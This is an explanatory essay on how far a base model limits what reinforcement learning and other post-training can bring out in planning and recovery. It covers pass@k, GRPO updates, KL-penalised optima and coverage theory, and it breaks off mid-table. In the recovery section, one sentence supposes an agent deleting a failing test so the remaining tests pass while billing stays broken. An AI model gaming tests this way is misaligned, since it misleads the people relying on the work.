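# Does the base model limit what post-training can bring out, and when should planning and recovery be trained?

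## The claim and the training stages it concerns

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the network to predict an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. All later training is called post-training, and it teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length and act through tools such as a code editor. Researchers disagree about how much post-training can add. One view is that it can only refine behaviours the base model already produces, so developers who want a model to plan ahead and recover from its own mistakes should start teaching those behaviours before post-training.

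It helps to write the model as a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt x, a model with weights θ produces a response y one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) × p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p_θ(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Running the model means drawing a sample from this distribution. Any one long response is very unlikely. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.95, the whole response has a probability of about 0.000035. The probability of a behaviour is more useful, and it is the total probability of all the responses that show that behaviour. For example, many different edits could fix a failing test, and they all count towards the probability that the model fixes it. Every stage of training changes θ, which moves probability towards some behaviours and away from others.

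### The training stages

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing. The model is trained on text such as web pages, code, books and academic papers. At each position in a document, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model of the same name, gives 30 trillion tokens for this stage. The procedure does not mark answers as good or bad, so the model is trained to predict a wrong proof on a forum as well as a correct one in a textbook. The resulting model knows a great deal and can continue most kinds of document, but as Microsoft AI points out, this training does not determine how the model should behave or approach a long task.

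Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller, selected data mix, with more mathematics and code and often some question-and-answer examples. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training, typically shorter than pre-training and longer than fine-tuning. *OctoThinker* (2025) cites hearsay that the term came from an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024.

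The looseness matters because many published "base models" have already gone through mid-training. One is the base model of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists among its mid-training data reasoning traces that two OpenAI models generated to exercise skills including goal management and backtracking. If this base model can backtrack, the ability may come from those traces and not from ordinary web text. Microsoft's model, by contrast, was not trained on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning.

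Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with example responses. As in pretraining, the model learns by next-token prediction, here raising the probability of each example response given its prompt. The examples can come from people or from a stronger model, and using a stronger model is called distillation. Because the examples come from outside the model, SFT can make responses likely that the model would almost never have sampled before. Olmo 3 follows SFT with preference tuning, which trains on pairs of responses, one better and one worse.

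Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own responses instead of supplied examples. It uses prompts for which a program can check the answer. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, called rollouts, the program checks them, and the update makes the successful ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, defines the reward v(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x as a fixed amount α if the response is correct and 0 otherwise.

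For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues give both the data and the elapsed time, which includes evaluation and crashes:

| Stage | Data | Elapsed time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens | about 44.5 days |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs later merged | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | about 1 day |
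| SFT | 2.25 million examples | about 2 days |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs | several days, at 18 hours per set of training runs |
| Reinforcement learning, with both program-checked and model-judged rewards | roughly 100,000 prompts | about 5 days |

The number of processors varied from row to row, so the number of days is only a rough guide to the compute used. After the first release, the team ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, and the scores were still rising when the training stopped.

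### Planning and recovery in one task

Suppose a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, has to make a program's date parser accept time zones. This trace is invented:

1. The agent reads the parser, searches for code that calls it, and finds that the billing module compares parsed dates with stored ones.
2. It writes: "Billing may need the same conversion later, so put it in a shared function instead of inside the parser. Then run the tests." *(planning)*
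3. It writes the shared function and calls it from the parser.
4. It runs the tests. A billing test fails, with an error about comparing a date that has a time zone with one that has none.
5. It writes: "The stored invoice dates have no time zone. The parser is fine, and billing needs the conversion too." *(recovery begins)*
6. It calls the shared function from billing and reruns the tests, which pass. *(recovery succeeds)*

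Planning means choosing subgoals or later steps before acting, so that they shape the present step. The edit at step 3 was planned because it would have been different without the thought at step 2. An agent that writes a to-do list but would have acted the same way without it has not planned.

Recovery means noticing that a step has failed and changing course so that the task still succeeds. An agent that just reran the same tests would not have changed course. Deleting the failing test would have made the remaining tests pass but left billing broken. Writing "wait, let me reconsider" counts as recovery only if something useful follows.

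To recover, a model must also be likely to take a good next step when the history already contains a mistake. Finished code and polished solutions contain few such histories, though bug reports and forum threads contain some. A model could therefore be good at writing parsers but poor at repairing one it has just broken.

### The argument

In April 2026 Jarrod Barnes, a research engineer who builds training environments for AI agents, argued that if what the base model can express limits later training, then some of the most important work belongs earlier. He wrote this after a small experiment that adapted a method from Meta. The Meta researchers, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), state the claim more firmly in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, writing that pre-training patterns "largely dictate what the model can ultimately do". They suspect that the usual order of training causes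 lasting faults in safety, factual accuracy and reasoning. To address this, they have an existing post-trained model rewrite passages of the pre-training text and judge the continuations that the new model proposes.

Neither Barnes nor Tan and colleagues set the reasoning out premise by premise, but to reach advice about planning and recovery it needs something like this:

1. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model samples.
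2. Nothing else in post-training makes up for what is missing.
3. Planning and recovery are often missing from base models, or too rare to reinforce.
4. Earlier training supplies them at less cost.

Therefore developers should invest in these behaviours earlier.

The point about sampling is close to a description of the algorithm. If the model never looks beyond the parser in any rollout of the date-parser task, training never rewards it for doing so. Olmo 3's training procedure discards any group of rollouts that all earned the same reward, because such a group contributes nothing to the update. How far this restricts the model in the long run is still debatable, because each update changes what the model samples next.

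Even if the base model strictly limited what reinforcement learning could bring out, the conclusion would not follow, because SFT can train a model on behavior it never samples itself. A few thousand demonstrations of agents repairing their own mistakes might be enough. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used example data in a similar way for mathematics and reasoning. Its first reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote answers that were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a second attempt that began with training on thousands of example reasoning traces, followed this with reinforcement learning, and then repeated both stages.

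The argument requires that demonstrations in post-training fail to supply the behaviour, or supply a worse version of it. This looks like the premise most open to challenge. Mid-training and post-training can use similar data. For example, Olmo 3's mid-training mix includes instruction data sampled from the SFT set of Tülu 3, an earlier post-training project. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why it matters at which stage the model sees such examples. Possible answers are that earlier training allows far more examples, or that it mixes them with more varied text.

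Whether base models lack planning and recovery is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models. *Thinking Mid-training*, a project page for part of the Meta work, argues that pre-training text prepares models badly for post-training because it lacks explicit reasoning traces. Microsoft's result is evidence against this. Its reinforcement learning started with no such traces, and the finished model scores 97.0% on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam. If reinforcement learning can work only on what the model samples, that base model must already have sampled some usable reasoning. An exam with short numerical answers is a poor guide to how well a model works as an agent, but the same model also solves 52.8% of SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software.

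The time and effort required can count for or against intervening at mid-training. Mid-training took the Olmo team only a day and a half, but someone has to generate the data, and changing an early stage means repeating every stage after it. The team also could not judge a mid-training mix by the base model's scores alone. In five major rounds of trial mixes, they put the resulting models through a quick SFT to see whether the gains survived.

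### From the superficial alignment hypothesis to reasoning models

The idea that post-training adds little is older than reasoning models. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning, and asked people to compare its answers to 300 test prompts with those of other chatbots. The raters judged its answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Their model also did better than one fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model gets nearly all of its "knowledge and capabilities" from pre-training and that later training teaches it which format to use with users.

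They concluded that a small post-training set is enough if the base model already has the ability. In 2026, Barnes started from nearly the same idea but concluded that pre-training should change.

The LIMA evidence was about how much people liked chat answers, and a better grasp of format could explain much of that preference. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, also tested models on objective benchmarks. A handful of examples was enough to teach the style, but accuracy in mathematics and multi-step questions kept rising with more examples, roughly following a power law. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

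Part of the trouble is that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

which is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target when it may use the model. The program can contain a prompt, a set of fine-tuning examples or some extra weights, and its length counts all of them. The true minimum is uncomputable, so they search for short programs and report upper bounds. On some tasks 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Getting the most out of a merely pre-trained model, however, typically took megabytes to gigabytes, while a post-trained version of the same model got there with far shorter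 programs.

On this account, pre-training makes a level of performance possible, and post-training shortens the program needed to get that performance from the model. Post-training therefore does more than change the format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the length of program needed for planning or recovery is still unknown.

The question returned in 2025 with reasoning models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) recounts how DeepSeek trained its first attempt, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without SFT, which raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes how the model began to check its own work and try other strategies without being shown how. At one point,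 which became known as the "aha moment", it stopped and re-evaluated what it had written. To many readers, reinforcement learning alone seemed to have produced recovery.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025) concluded that the abilities of models trained with RLVR "remain bounded by those of their base models". It compared the models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which counts even solutions that a base model rarely finds. Other groups reported real gains over the base model on synthetic tasks that pre-training had barely covered. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trace much of the disagreement to the pre-training data. When the contents of that data are unknown, nobody can tell which skills a base model had before reinforcement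 learning.

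## What it means for a base model to be able to express a behaviour

The argument for earlier training rests on the claim that post-training can only bring out what the base model can already produce. "Can produce" has at least five meanings. Take the recovery in the date-parser task, where the agent repairs billing after a failed test. Someone who believes that a base model can already do this might mean that:

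1. some setting of the network's weights would produce it;
2. the base model's present weights give it a probability above zero;
3. it turns up within a number of attempts that someone could afford;
4. the right prompt, hint or partial solution brings it out;
5. the model has each of the skills it requires, even if it never puts them together.

A base model can express a behaviour almost by definition if all that's required is that some setting of its weights would produce the behaviour, or that the model gives it a non-zero probability. The dispute is about whether the behaviour appears within a practical number of samples, whether it appears when the model is given help, and whether the model has the separate skills the behaviour requires. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

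### Meanings that exclude almost nothing

In one sense, a base model can express a behaviour if some setting of its weights produces that behaviour. Post-training normally changes only the weights and keeps the architecture, so anything the finished model does meets this definition. The definition still rules out some behaviours, because a small network cannot compute everything, however it is trained. But the same limit applies during pre-training, so it gives no reason to train anything earlier.

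A narrower, more informative version covers only the behaviours that a small change to the model can bring out. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained one vector per layer and added it to the network's internal state. The vectors were the same for every input, so any difference between the model's answers to two questions has to come from the original network. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, adding the vectors raised average accuracy from 0.620 to 0.746. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, reached 0.745 with about 200 times as many trained parameters.

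This version of the claim can turn out to be false. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on early checkpoints of one model, the vectors helped with text classification after 9 billion tokens of pre-training. On science questions and other harder tasks, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until 105 billion tokens. But all 17 tasks had labelled answers, so the results are weak evidence about long tasks that use tools.

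Non-zero probability is an even easier test to pass. The network's last layer gives each token i a score z_i, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step. The probability of a response is the product of these probabilities, so it is positive too. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is true of every finite response that the generation rules permit, including the correct billing repair, a page of random characters and a novel that nobody has written yet. Even an untrained network with random weights gives each of these responses a positive probability.

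Some samplers make certain responses impossible. A common setting, top-p 0.95, keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability and sets the probability of the rest to zero. But the experimenter can turn this setting off.

Even careful definitions can have this meaning. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that set includes every problem whose answer the agent could type, so no training could enlarge it. In practice, the paper counts the problems the agent solves within 64 attempts, and training can enlarge that set.

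### Pass@k and the sampling budget

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a test with many problems, researchers average this over the problems. It rises quickly with k:

| Success rate per attempt | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 1,024 | k = 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 57% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
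| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 64% | 99.97% |
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.06% | 1% | 8% |

If a model makes the billing repair once in a thousand attempts, someone who samples it 64 times will probably think it incapable, while someone who samples it 1,024 times will probably see the repair. Saying that a model "cannot" do something therefore means little without the number of samples, which varies a lot across published work. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats a problem as out of reach if the chance of solving it in 256 attempts is at most 40%, a success rate of about 0.002 or less per attempt. The billing repair would be out of reach by that rule. Wu and colleagues took as many as 16,384 samples on some tasks, which would almost certainly have been enough to find it.

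A model's effective support is the set of behaviours it produces often enough to appear within a stated sampling budget. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use a similar idea, "accessible support", because they consider non-zero probability too weak a test for claims about capability. They distinguish behaviours that ordinary sampling produces reliably, rare behaviours that need many attempts, and behaviours behind a "barrier", which the model reaches only through a series of unlikely intermediate steps.

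If "can express" means succeeding within a fixed number of attempts, the claim that post-training only brings out what the base model can already express can be tested, and may be false. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) counted 538 cases in which one of five starting models failed to solve a mathematics problem in 256 attempts. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning and a few solutions written by a teacher model. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 but failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved. This is evidence against a strict limit on post-training as a whole, but it does not show that reinforcement learning alone can exceed the limit, because the teacher's solutions came from outside the model.

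Premise 1 of the argument is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model samples, so the number of samples that matters is the number drawn in training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* sampled eight responses per prompt in its own training runs. At a success rate of 0.001, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight would contain a success. But a training run covers thousands of prompts, and what the model learns from one may help with another, so we can't tell from any single value of k whether training will find the behaviour.

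Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c succeed, with n at least as large as k:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. With 10 attempts and 2 successes, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. This method is right on average because any five of the ten attempts are a fair sample of five. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the earlier formula instead gives 67%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

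### How pass@k can mislead

A model can get the right answer by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved every problem at least once. Random guessing among 30 values has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in just 64 tries, so this result is poor evidence of reasoning. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for the same reason, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32. Coding problems give safer evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

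*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* checked for guessing by having people read the model's reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 problems at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning. On the much harder AIME 2024, after removing problems that looked easy to guess, the readers found valid reasoning for five of six such rarely solved problems and set aside a seventh as ambiguous. Guessing therefore does not explain the result, although the samples are small.

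Dragoi and colleagues propose a different measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On five sets of mathematics problems that differed from the training problems, the starting model solved 14.9% of them at least a fifth of the time and 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After one form of reinforcement learning, these figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, in which large values of k put nearly all the weight on very small values of τ. Cover@τ therefore measures reliability better. Rare successes still matter for the argument about post-training if the reasoning behind them is sound, because reinforcement learning builds on them.

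Sampling settings also change the result. Experimenters usually divide the scores z_i by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a high temperature spreads probability more evenly. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tested its models at 0.6, partly because the base model did worse above 1.0, but sampled at 1.0 in its own training runs. A solution could therefore be common in the test and rarer in training, or the reverse.

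The prompt matters too. The same paper gave base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison fair, and the models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses. Wu and colleagues had to clean up answers before marking them, because their checker expected a factorisation in the form "3 × 11 × 17" and base models tended to write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17". Without the clean-up, a model that could factorise numbers would have seemed unable to.

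Length limits can hide ability in the same way. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the trained models scored 0.68 and the starting models scored 0.44. Many of the starting models' failures were unfinished answers, and the same models scored 0.80 when given about 64,000 tokens.

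For agents, the limit applies to rounds of interaction as well as attempts, so Zhai and colleagues measure pass@(k, T), the chance of success in k attempts of at most T rounds each. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to look up who the director is, then search for that person. If it can search only once, more attempts will not help unless it already knows or guesses the answer. Similarly, an agent that has to stop after its first test run cannot recover from a failed test, however many attempts it gets.

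Finally, no number of failures can show that a behaviour is absent. After n failures and no successes, the success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. That is 31% for 8 attempts and 1.2% for 256. Wu and colleagues calculate about 0.037% for 8,192 attempts. At that rate, the behaviour would still appear about 37 times in 100,000 training attempts.

It is easy to mistake a rare behaviour for an absent one. Yang checked 144 physics problems that a trained model had solved and its starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. After more sampling or a reading of the solutions, only five (3.5%) still counted as newly solved.

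### Behaviours that need help to appear

A base model may have an ability that plain sampling rarely shows. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested base models on real software repairs, using a procedure adapted to them. One Qwen model edited source files and ran tests in a large share of its attempts. It was weakest at recovering, refining its work and finishing reliably. This fits the view that base models lack recovery skills, but the result comes from one model under one procedure, and a better prompt might have drawn out more.

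Sometimes a model can carry out a solution but does not start it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* describes this in a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems.

In that 2026 paper, the researchers inserted the opening of a valid solution into the model's own failed attempts, and the model completed 17.6% of them correctly. Shorter cues without arithmetic had no effect. Most attempts still failed, so finding a valid opening was only part of the model's difficulty.

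The help given to a base model can also supply what the model lacks. Gröger and colleagues trained models on an arbitrary letter cipher, which no model could have known beforehand. In their account, training taught the models the cipher's substitution table, which the base model already had the ability to use. A prompt containing the table could have much the same effect, so if any prompt is allowed, almost any behaviour counts as one the base model can express.

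The test is therefore useful only if the help is limited. If the agent repairs the billing code after someone adds "if a test fails, find the cause before editing again" to the prompt, the model could already find the cause but didn't do so by default. If the agent succeeds only when told that the stored invoice dates have no time zone, the hint contains the diagnosis. The program-length measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues partly addresses this problem by counting the length of the prompt.

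A prompt that fails to elicit a behaviour is weaker evidence about what the base model can express than one that succeeds. Gröger and colleagues found that examples in a prompt and fine-tuning changed a model's internal state in largely different directions, even when the resulting behaviour was similar. Light fine-tuning may therefore bring out a behaviour that prompting misses.

### Skills without the complete solution

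A model might be able to search for code, read an error message and edit a file, yet never do these things in the order that a repair requires. Suppose a task requires five choices about what to do next, and the model makes each one correctly a tenth of the time. Even if it carries out every step perfectly, it will get all five choices right only once in 100,000 attempts on average. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the success of reinforcement learning can depend on how often the base model picks the right next step.

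Under this meaning, "post-training only refines what is there" is a much weaker claim. If reinforcement learning taught a model to chain skills it had never chained before, most people would call the result a new ability, and planning may be such an ability. The claim also depends on how finely we divide a task into skills. If writing a single token counts as a skill, every solution is a combination of skills the model already has, and the claim is empty again.

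Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, places each pairing of a model and a task on two axes. Full-solution support is how readily the model produces complete, successful solutions within a feasible sampling budget. Primitive coverage is how reliably it carries out each component skill, or primitive, when it does not have to decide what comes next. Three regimes follow:

| Regime | Full-solution support | Primitive coverage | Example in the date-parser task |
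| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amplification | High | High | Some attempts already repair billing |
| Composition-limited | Low | High | The model can explain the error and edit billing when asked, but does not go from one to the other by itself |
| Acquisition-limited | Low | Low | The model cannot explain the error even when asked directly |

In the amplification regime, Qu expects ordinary reinforcement learning to work, with most of the gain at small k. In the composition-limited regime, it may work if some attempts succeed. Otherwise the model needs examples of complete solutions, easier tasks first, or rewards for intermediate steps. In the acquisition-limited regime, Qu recommends teaching the missing skills before or alongside reinforcement learning.

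A model could also score high on complete solutions and low on the component skills. Qu treats this as a sign that the measurement is flawed, since the model may be solving the task by a different method or remembering the answer.

The boundaries between regimes are gradual and move with the budget. Qu counts even a solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts as a case for amplification, though few of the budgets above would be large enough to find it. Primitive coverage is the less well established of the two axes. In Qu's small experiments, some models used a skill inside complete solutions but failed when asked for it alone. Qu also does not claim to have shown that primitive coverage improves predictions beyond what full-solution support gives.

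The regimes show that premise 3 of the argument, that planning and recovery are missing or too rare to reinforce, covers two problems. If a model can diagnose an error but never does so on its own, it may need only some complete examples of recovery. A model that cannot diagnose the error has more to learn, though even then Qu's suggested remedies include SFT and distillation as well as mid-training.

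## Why reinforcement learning depends on what the model already produces

Premise 1, that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model samples, is almost exactly right for a single training step on a single problem. The theory gives much weaker support for the claim that this also limits what the network can do after thousands of steps on thousands of problems.

### One GRPO update

A common algorithm for RLVR is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Suppose a developer uses it to train a coding agent on the date-parser task, with eight attempts per group and a reward of 1 only if the whole test suite passes. One update goes like this:

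1. The model makes eight attempts, sampling each token from its current probabilities.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt. Say one attempt repairs billing and scores 1, and the other seven score 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, 0.125, from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.33. The result is the attempt's advantage: about +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure.
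4. The algorithm changes the weights to push up the probability of each token in the successful attempt and push down the probability of each token in the failures, in proportion to the advantages.

In symbols, for G attempts y₁ … y_G with rewards r_i, mean reward r̄ and standard deviation σ:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

update direction = Σ_i A_i ∇_θ log p_θ(y_i | x)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and ∇_θ log p_θ(y_i | x) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of attempt y_i fastest. Full implementations also limit how much one update can change the model.

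If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the whole sum is 0. The model learns nothing from the group, which uses as much compute as any other. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run on a task far beyond the base model's reach, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. It lists as remedies an easier task, a curriculum, and a check before training that some groups contain both successes and failures.

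At a success rate of 0.001, nearly every group of eight fails in this way. Larger groups find more successes, but the signal from a rare behaviour is weak even with unlimited sampling. Suppose a task depends on a single token, and the model gives the right one a probability p. Averaged over many attempts, a reward of 1 for the right token raises that token's score (the z_i that goes into the softmax) by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly offsets this, but only in groups that contain a success.

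### The optimum under a KL penalty

Many training recipes also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point π₀. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's responses, of the log of the new probability divided by the old one. The aim is then to find the distribution π that maximises

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

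r(y) − β [ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies every correct response by e^(1/β) relative to every incorrect one. If the starting model is correct with total probability c, the optimum is correct with probability

c* = c·e^(1/β) / (1 − c + c·e^(1/β))

| Success rate before training | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
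| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

How much reinforcement learning can raise the success rate depends on β. In the column for β = 0.2, a correct answer that appeared once in a hundred attempts now appears in most of them, while a one-in-a-million answer is still too rare to find in practice. That seems to strongly support the view that reinforcement learning only refines, but at 0.05 even the one-in-a-million answer becomes nearly certain. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) gives 0.001 as the current standard setting, at which the multiplier is e^1000, or about 10^434. Some recipes have no penalty. In that limit, as Wu and colleagues show, the optimum is the base model restricted to its correct responses,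 so it succeeds every time, however rare success was before.

The penalty therefore poorly explains why rare behaviours stay rare. The optimum describes where training would end if the correct responses were already known. In a real run, they have to be found by sampling, and a one-in-a-million answer may never be sampled, whatever the value of β.

The formula does support the refinement view in another way. Every correct response gets the same multiplier, so the ratio between the probabilities of two correct responses stays as it was in the base model. Suppose the agent can pass the tests either by planning a shared function or by patching the parser and billing separately, and the base model patches a hundred times as often. At the optimum, the model still patches a hundred times as often, because both approaches pass the tests and earn the same reward.

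### The support-preservation theorem

The strictest version of premise 1 is a theorem by Wu and colleagues. They define a model's support as the set of correct responses to which it gives a probability above zero, and argue that reinforcement learning on the model's own samples can never add to this set. The proof starts with the base model and proceeds one update at a time. A response with zero probability is never sampled, so it contributes nothing to the update and its probability stays at zero. The same is true of every later update. Therefore, even with unlimited attempts, the trained model cannot solve a problem that the base model could never solve.

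This requires probabilities of exactly zero, which a softmax never produces. The proof also assumes that if a response contributes nothing to the update, its probability stays at zero. This holds if training can adjust each response's probability separately, as in a table with one row per response. In a neural network, the same weights determine the probabilities of all responses, so an update based on one response can raise the probability of another that the model has never sampled.

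To deal with the missing zeros, Wu and colleagues prove a second result about responses whose base probability is below a small threshold τ. After an update, the probability of any such response is at most

γ + (1 − γ) · e^(1/β) · (τ + √(2δ))

where γ is the weight the update gives to a separate source of exploratory responses, and δ is a limit on the KL divergence between the current model and the base model. The limit has to be very tight for the formula to rule anything out. With no added exploration and β = 0.2, the bound is above 1 unless δ is below about 0.00002. Raising a success rate from 1% to 60%, as in the table, already takes a KL divergence of about 2.1. So the bound applies to a model that has hardly moved from its starting point, and is uninformative about one that has learned a lot.

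### The cost of finding a success

A more useful result would allow for small probabilities and count the attempts needed. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, do this for a wide class of algorithms that learn by sampling from the model. Their measure is the coverage coefficient:

C = max over x, y of π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

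C is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm in this class must either check a sizeable share of all possible responses or draw a number of samples that grows with C, up to a ceiling that depends on β. The worst case is a single prompt with one hidden good response. An algorithm can sample from the base model until that response appears, or it can search for weights that make the response likely, but the search takes time exponential in the number of adjustable weights.

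Foster and colleagues point to an existing algorithm that seeks out informative responses and needs few reward checks even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to run it in a reasonable time. In this theory, the base model's contribution is to reduce computation by narrowing the search.

The result covers only training that adjusts a final layer on top of fixed features, so the network cannot learn new internal representations. The target π*, which is the optimum under the KL penalty, may also be a poor solver. At β = 0.2, C cannot exceed e^5, or about 148, even for the one-in-a-million answer, because the optimum produces that answer only 0.015% of the time.

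Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, ask instead what it costs to become reliable. They also keep the features fixed, and assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response, N tokens long, with k possible tokens at each position. If the base model gives the correct response a probability α, a variant of the usual algorithm can raise this to 1 − ε with a number of reward checks on the order of

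(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

where γ now measures how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones. When α is small, halving it roughly doubles the cost. If the base model does no better than guessing, α is 1/k^N, and the cost grows exponentially with the length of the response. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm that checks only complete responses can do much better.

Checking each token as the model writes it reduces the worst-case term from k^N to about N·k. For a task with five decisions and ten options at each, that is a drop from 100,000 to 50. Foster and colleagues similarly conclude that, under an extra assumption, exploring step by step requires the base model to give reasonable probability to each next step, but not to the whole solution. The barrier therefore depends on the reward as well as on the base model. In practice, it is hard to find something that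 can judge a step. In the date-parser task, a test suite can check whether billing works at the end, but no simple program can determine at step 2 whether a shared function is a good plan.

### Why coverage predicts better than average loss

If later success depends on how often the base model produces good responses, a developer might hope to read this off the pre-training loss, which measures how well the model predicts text on average. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why that can mislead. They define a coverage profile, which is the share of responses in the data to which the model gives less than about 1/N of the probability that the data give them:

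Cov_N = Pr[ π_data(y | x) / π_model(y | x) ≥ N ]

A low value is good. The loss depends on the average of the log of this ratio, while the coverage profile depends on how often the ratio is very large. Take an invented case in which the data contain exactly one good answer to each prompt:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
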